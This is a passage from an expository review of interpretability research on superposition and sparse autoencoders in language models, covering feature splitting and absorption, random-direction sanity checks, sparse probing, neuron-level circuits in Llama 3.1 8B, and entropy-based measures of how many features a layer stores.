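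However, this splitting can also occur when the data have no finer features. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Makelov and colleagues, who drew points from two round clusters in 100 dimensions. A randomly constructed dictionary with 1,000 latents had a lower combined error and sparsity penalty than the best dictionary with two latents.

The penalty can also distort a dictionary that has enough latents. Suppose one feature is "begins with S" and another is "is the word *short*". If each feature has its own latent and the two latents' directions are at right angles, the word "short" activates both at strength 1, for a penalty of 2. A single latent that points halfway between the two directions can reconstruct the same activations at strength 1.41. The penalty is therefore lower if the "short" latent has a direction that includes the first-letter feature and the S latent does not activate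 on this word. Shi and colleagues report this pattern, called absorption, in a dictionary for Gemma-2-2b. Dictionaries that are too narrow also have the problem of feature hedging.

Features that vary continuously are even harder to count. In experiments on Llama 3.1 8B that Shi and colleagues cite, dictionaries used many more latents to cover a curved representation, such as that of years, than the curve has dimensions. Each latent responded to part of the range.

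Different training runs do not always find the same latents either. In one comparison, 94% of a dictionary's 3,072 latents had a close match in a second dictionary trained from another random start. Another study found that the latents that reappear across runs carry most of the useful signal. The rest mostly respond to rare surface patterns, but they lie in a subspace that does reappear. Runs can thus find the same important part of the space but divide it into different features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) likewise warns that an autoencoder can work well without reproducible features.

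### Dictionaries that stay close to random directions

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether a dictionary has found the model's features if it rebuilds the activations well and people can describe its latents. They began with synthetic data, placing 3,200 features in random directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 present on average. They gave each autoencoder the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity.

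Three of the four types of autoencoder explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features; one found 3 out of 3,200. The fourth type, which allows a fixed number of active latents on every input, recovered 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real data, the fourth type recovered 43% and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent.

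This test is demanding because 100 dimensions are barely enough. The compressed sensing formula k log(n/k), with its constant set to 1, gives a width of about 101 for these numbers. But the fourth type succeeded in the simpler case, so the features were recoverable there.

Korznikov and colleagues then trained dictionaries of 73,728 latents on a layer of Gemma-2-2b with 2,304 dimensions. In one version, each latent's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction, which means that it could turn by at most 37 degrees. The scores run from 0 to 1:

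| Test | Ordinary training | Directions kept near random |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of descriptions in predicting activity | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The restriction still leaves each direction room to align with a feature. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to a random vector can have a similarity of 0.6 to any feature at right angles to that vector, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. The encoder, which determines when each latent is active, was also trained. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions, the explained variance fell to 0.58 and the editing score to about 0.6, although the dictionary could still match an ordinary one at detecting concepts. Training the directions therefore matters, but it barely changes the results of several standard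 tests. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not of sparse autoencoders.

People can also find meaning in random directions. Shi and colleagues cite a study of the language model BERT in which annotators looked for patterns in the sentences that scored highest along a given direction. They found one for 80% of the model's own coordinates, 82% of random directions and 14% of random sets of sentences. A convincing description is therefore weak evidence that the model has a corresponding feature. The evidence from Bricken and colleagues is stronger because it includes effects on the model's predictions and a comparison with shuffled weights.

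A model's activations may have sparse structure that autoencoders recover poorly, so an autoencoder's failure does not show that sparse features are absent. Barin-Pacela and colleagues used iterative inference with a learned dictionary to detect concepts in Gemma-2-2b, and it did better than sparse autoencoders on all eight of their datasets.

### What counts as one feature

Even a perfect method could not count features without a definition of a feature. If a feature is anything that would have its own neuron in a sufficiently large network, the count depends on the size of that network. For example, base64 might have a single neuron in a modest network and dozens in a huge one.

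*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) instead treats a feature as a property of the input text that exists whether or not any model represents it. The number of such properties has no obvious limit, so the useful question is how many a given layer represents in a form that later layers can read.

Bereska and Gavves define features as things that cannot be broken down further, which would exclude many latents. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which a second autoencoder was trained on the 49,152 latent directions of a GPT-2 dictionary. It explained 55% of their variance using 2,304 more basic directions, about four for each latent. Many of the original latents may therefore be combinations of simpler features.

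A neuron is polysemantic only if it responds to unrelated features, so the relevant count is of unrelated features. A neuron that responded to "the" in a hundred contexts would still seem to have one meaning, even if a dictionary had a hundred latents for it. For a layer of 512 neurons, Bricken and colleagues found 3,636 latents after excluding those that were never or almost never active. If every seven of these were variants of one feature, the layer would have about 519 features, slightly more than it has neurons, but if every ten were, it would have about 364, fewer than it has neurons. The dictionary also misses part of what the layer does, so the true number is probably higher. The layer therefore probably has more unrelated features than neurons, but this conclusion depends on how broadly one defines a feature.

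### Neurons that do have clear meanings

Some neurons in trained networks are easy to interpret. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2024) cites vision models with neurons that detect curves and others that detect boundaries between fine and coarse texture. These neurons fit the theory reasonably well. Curves are common and useful in many images, and the toy models give frequent, important features their own dimensions. Curves also vary continuously in orientation, so different neurons can cover different orientations, as sparse coding units do for edges. The neuron for cat faces and car fronts, by contrast, combines features that are much rarer and more specific.

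Researchers use sparse probing to look for neurons dedicated to a single feature in language models. They choose a feature, such as whether a passage is written in a particular programming language, and train a classifier to detect it from the activations of only a few neurons. If one neuron is enough, the layer may have a neuron dedicated to that feature.

Zhao and colleagues summarize a 2023 study in which Gurnee and colleagues used this method and found that early layers tended to represent many features in superposition, while middle layers included dedicated neurons for high-level features. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), the early layers used mixed neurons for features like compound words, and the dedicated neurons detected broader contexts such as a programming language. This could be because compound words far outnumber programming languages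 and each compound word is rare.

Sparse probing has two limits. A neuron that predicts one feature well may also respond to features the researchers did not test. A feature that needs several neurons may have a direction that is not aligned with the neuron axes, without overlapping any other feature.

### Circuits made of neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use experiments on Llama 3.1 8B to dispute the assumption that neurons are too mixed to give compact explanations. Because of that assumption, researchers have usually built circuits from autoencoder latents. A circuit is a small part of a model that accounts for its behaviour on some task.

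Their main task was to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "the secretaries near the cars have". They ranked units by their estimated effect on the answer, kept the highest-ranked ones, and replaced the activations of the rest with their averages. A good circuit preserves the model's preference for the correct verb, and removing it destroys that preference.

Arora and colleagues trace the poor reputation of neurons to two choices in earlier work:

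- Earlier comparisons used the outputs of MLP layers, after a matrix has mixed the neurons together. Circuits made of the neurons themselves were about 100 times smaller. Arora and colleagues suggest that this is because the neurons have a privileged basis and the outputs do not.
- The usual method for estimating a unit's effect is noisy in deep models. With a better method, about 200 neurons were enough for a nearly perfect circuit, and neurons did as well as autoencoder latents.

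An explanation built from sparse latents can still be long. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that between about 10,700 and 31,100 latents in Gemma-2-2b received a nonzero score on a single example. The model has 239,616 MLP neurons in all. Whether the units are latents or neurons, getting a small circuit depends on ranking them and discarding most of them.

Arora and colleagues also studied questions such as "What is the capital of the state that contains Dallas?" They found 257 neurons with large effects on this example and selected 23 whose descriptions seemed meaningful. These fell into six groups, including one for Texas and one for naming a capital. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states. For most of 50 such questions, rescaling a single neuron changed the model's top answer from the capital to the state.

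This is good evidence that single neurons can have specific and important roles in a task, but not that they are monosemantic. Suppose a neuron responds to ten unrelated features, one of which is state capitals, and each is present on one input in a thousand. On questions about state capitals, the other nine features are all absent about 99% of the time, so the neuron looks dedicated to capitals. The sparsity that makes it worthwhile for features to share neurons also makes the sharing hard to see within one task. Finding it would require examining the same neurons on many kinds of text, as Bricken and colleagues did for their small model.

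The comparison weakens one argument for autoencoders, because neurons can give compact explanations of particular behaviours even when a layer has fewer neurons than features. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### Measuring superposition without a list of features

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, propose a measure that does not require knowing the features. They train a sparse autoencoder on a layer and calculate pᵢ, the share of all latent activity that belongs to latent i. The number of effective features is then

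F = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

F is 1,000 if 1,000 latents are equally active overall, and much smaller if a few of them account for most of the activity. Dividing F by the number of neurons, m, gives the effective features per neuron. Bereska and colleagues interpret any value above 1 as superposition.

In toy models, the measure had a correlation of 0.94 with the known amount of superposition. In networks trained on algorithmic tasks, the measure was no higher than 1, which Bereska and colleagues attribute to inputs that are not sparse. In Pythia-70M, a small language model, it peaked in the early MLP layers and then declined, which agrees with the sparse-probing results. Dropout reduced the measure, perhaps because storing features redundantly leaves room for fewer of them.

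The measure gives rare features little weight, even though theory predicts that they are the most likely to share neurons. Suppose a layer of 512 neurons has 1,000 features, and 100 common ones account for 90% of the activity while 900 rare ones account for the rest. F is then about 172, or 0.34 per neuron, which suggests no superposition even though the layer has almost twice as many features as neurons. The measure can also be too high if the dictionary splits features. Bereska and colleagues report that it stabilizes as dictionaries grow if the sparsity penalty is suitable.

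Not every trained network seems to have more features than neurons. Shi and colleagues describe a study of a transformer that forecasts time series. Widening a dictionary for its MLP activations changed performance by only 0.2% on average, and many of the latents were never active. The study's author concluded that this model does not need superposition. The study covers only one layer of one model, but it suggests that results from language models may not apply to other kinds of models.

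The feature count is less ambiguous at the output of a language model, where the model has to score each token in its vocabulary. Llama 3.1 8B scores about 128,000 tokens using only 4,096 dimensions, so if each token is a feature, there are about 31 features per dimension. Shi and colleagues discuss work by Liu and colleagues, who used this count to explain why the loss of language models falls roughly in proportion to 1/m as their width m grows. Their measurements fit the explanation, but they cover only the output matrix and not the MLP layers, where the neurons are.

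An experiment by Kong and colleagues, also described in the survey, bears more directly on neurons. They split each neuron into several with fewer connections, so the network had more neurons but the same number of nonzero weights. This made neurons less polysemantic and improved accuracy, especially where many features had shared each neuron. The method worked for networks that compute logical functions and for image classifiers. The result suggests that a shortage of neurons had reduced these networks' accuracy. A mere rotation of the features would not explain that loss. However, random splits did almost as well as deliberate ones, and splitting also made the weights sparser, which may have helped for other reasons.

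Shi and colleagues propose a more exact measurement, the packing degree. To compute it, a researcher would choose a list of features, a type of decoder and a permitted error, count how many overlapping features on the list one such decoder can read from the layer, and divide that count by m. They list it among the measurements still to be made in trained networks. Board-game models would be a convenient place to start, because the board position provides a list of features in advance. In one chess model, trained probes scored 0.98 for coverage of the known board properties, while the latents of a sparse autoencoder scored 0.48 on the same activations. A count based on the autoencoder alone would have missed many features that the layer represents.
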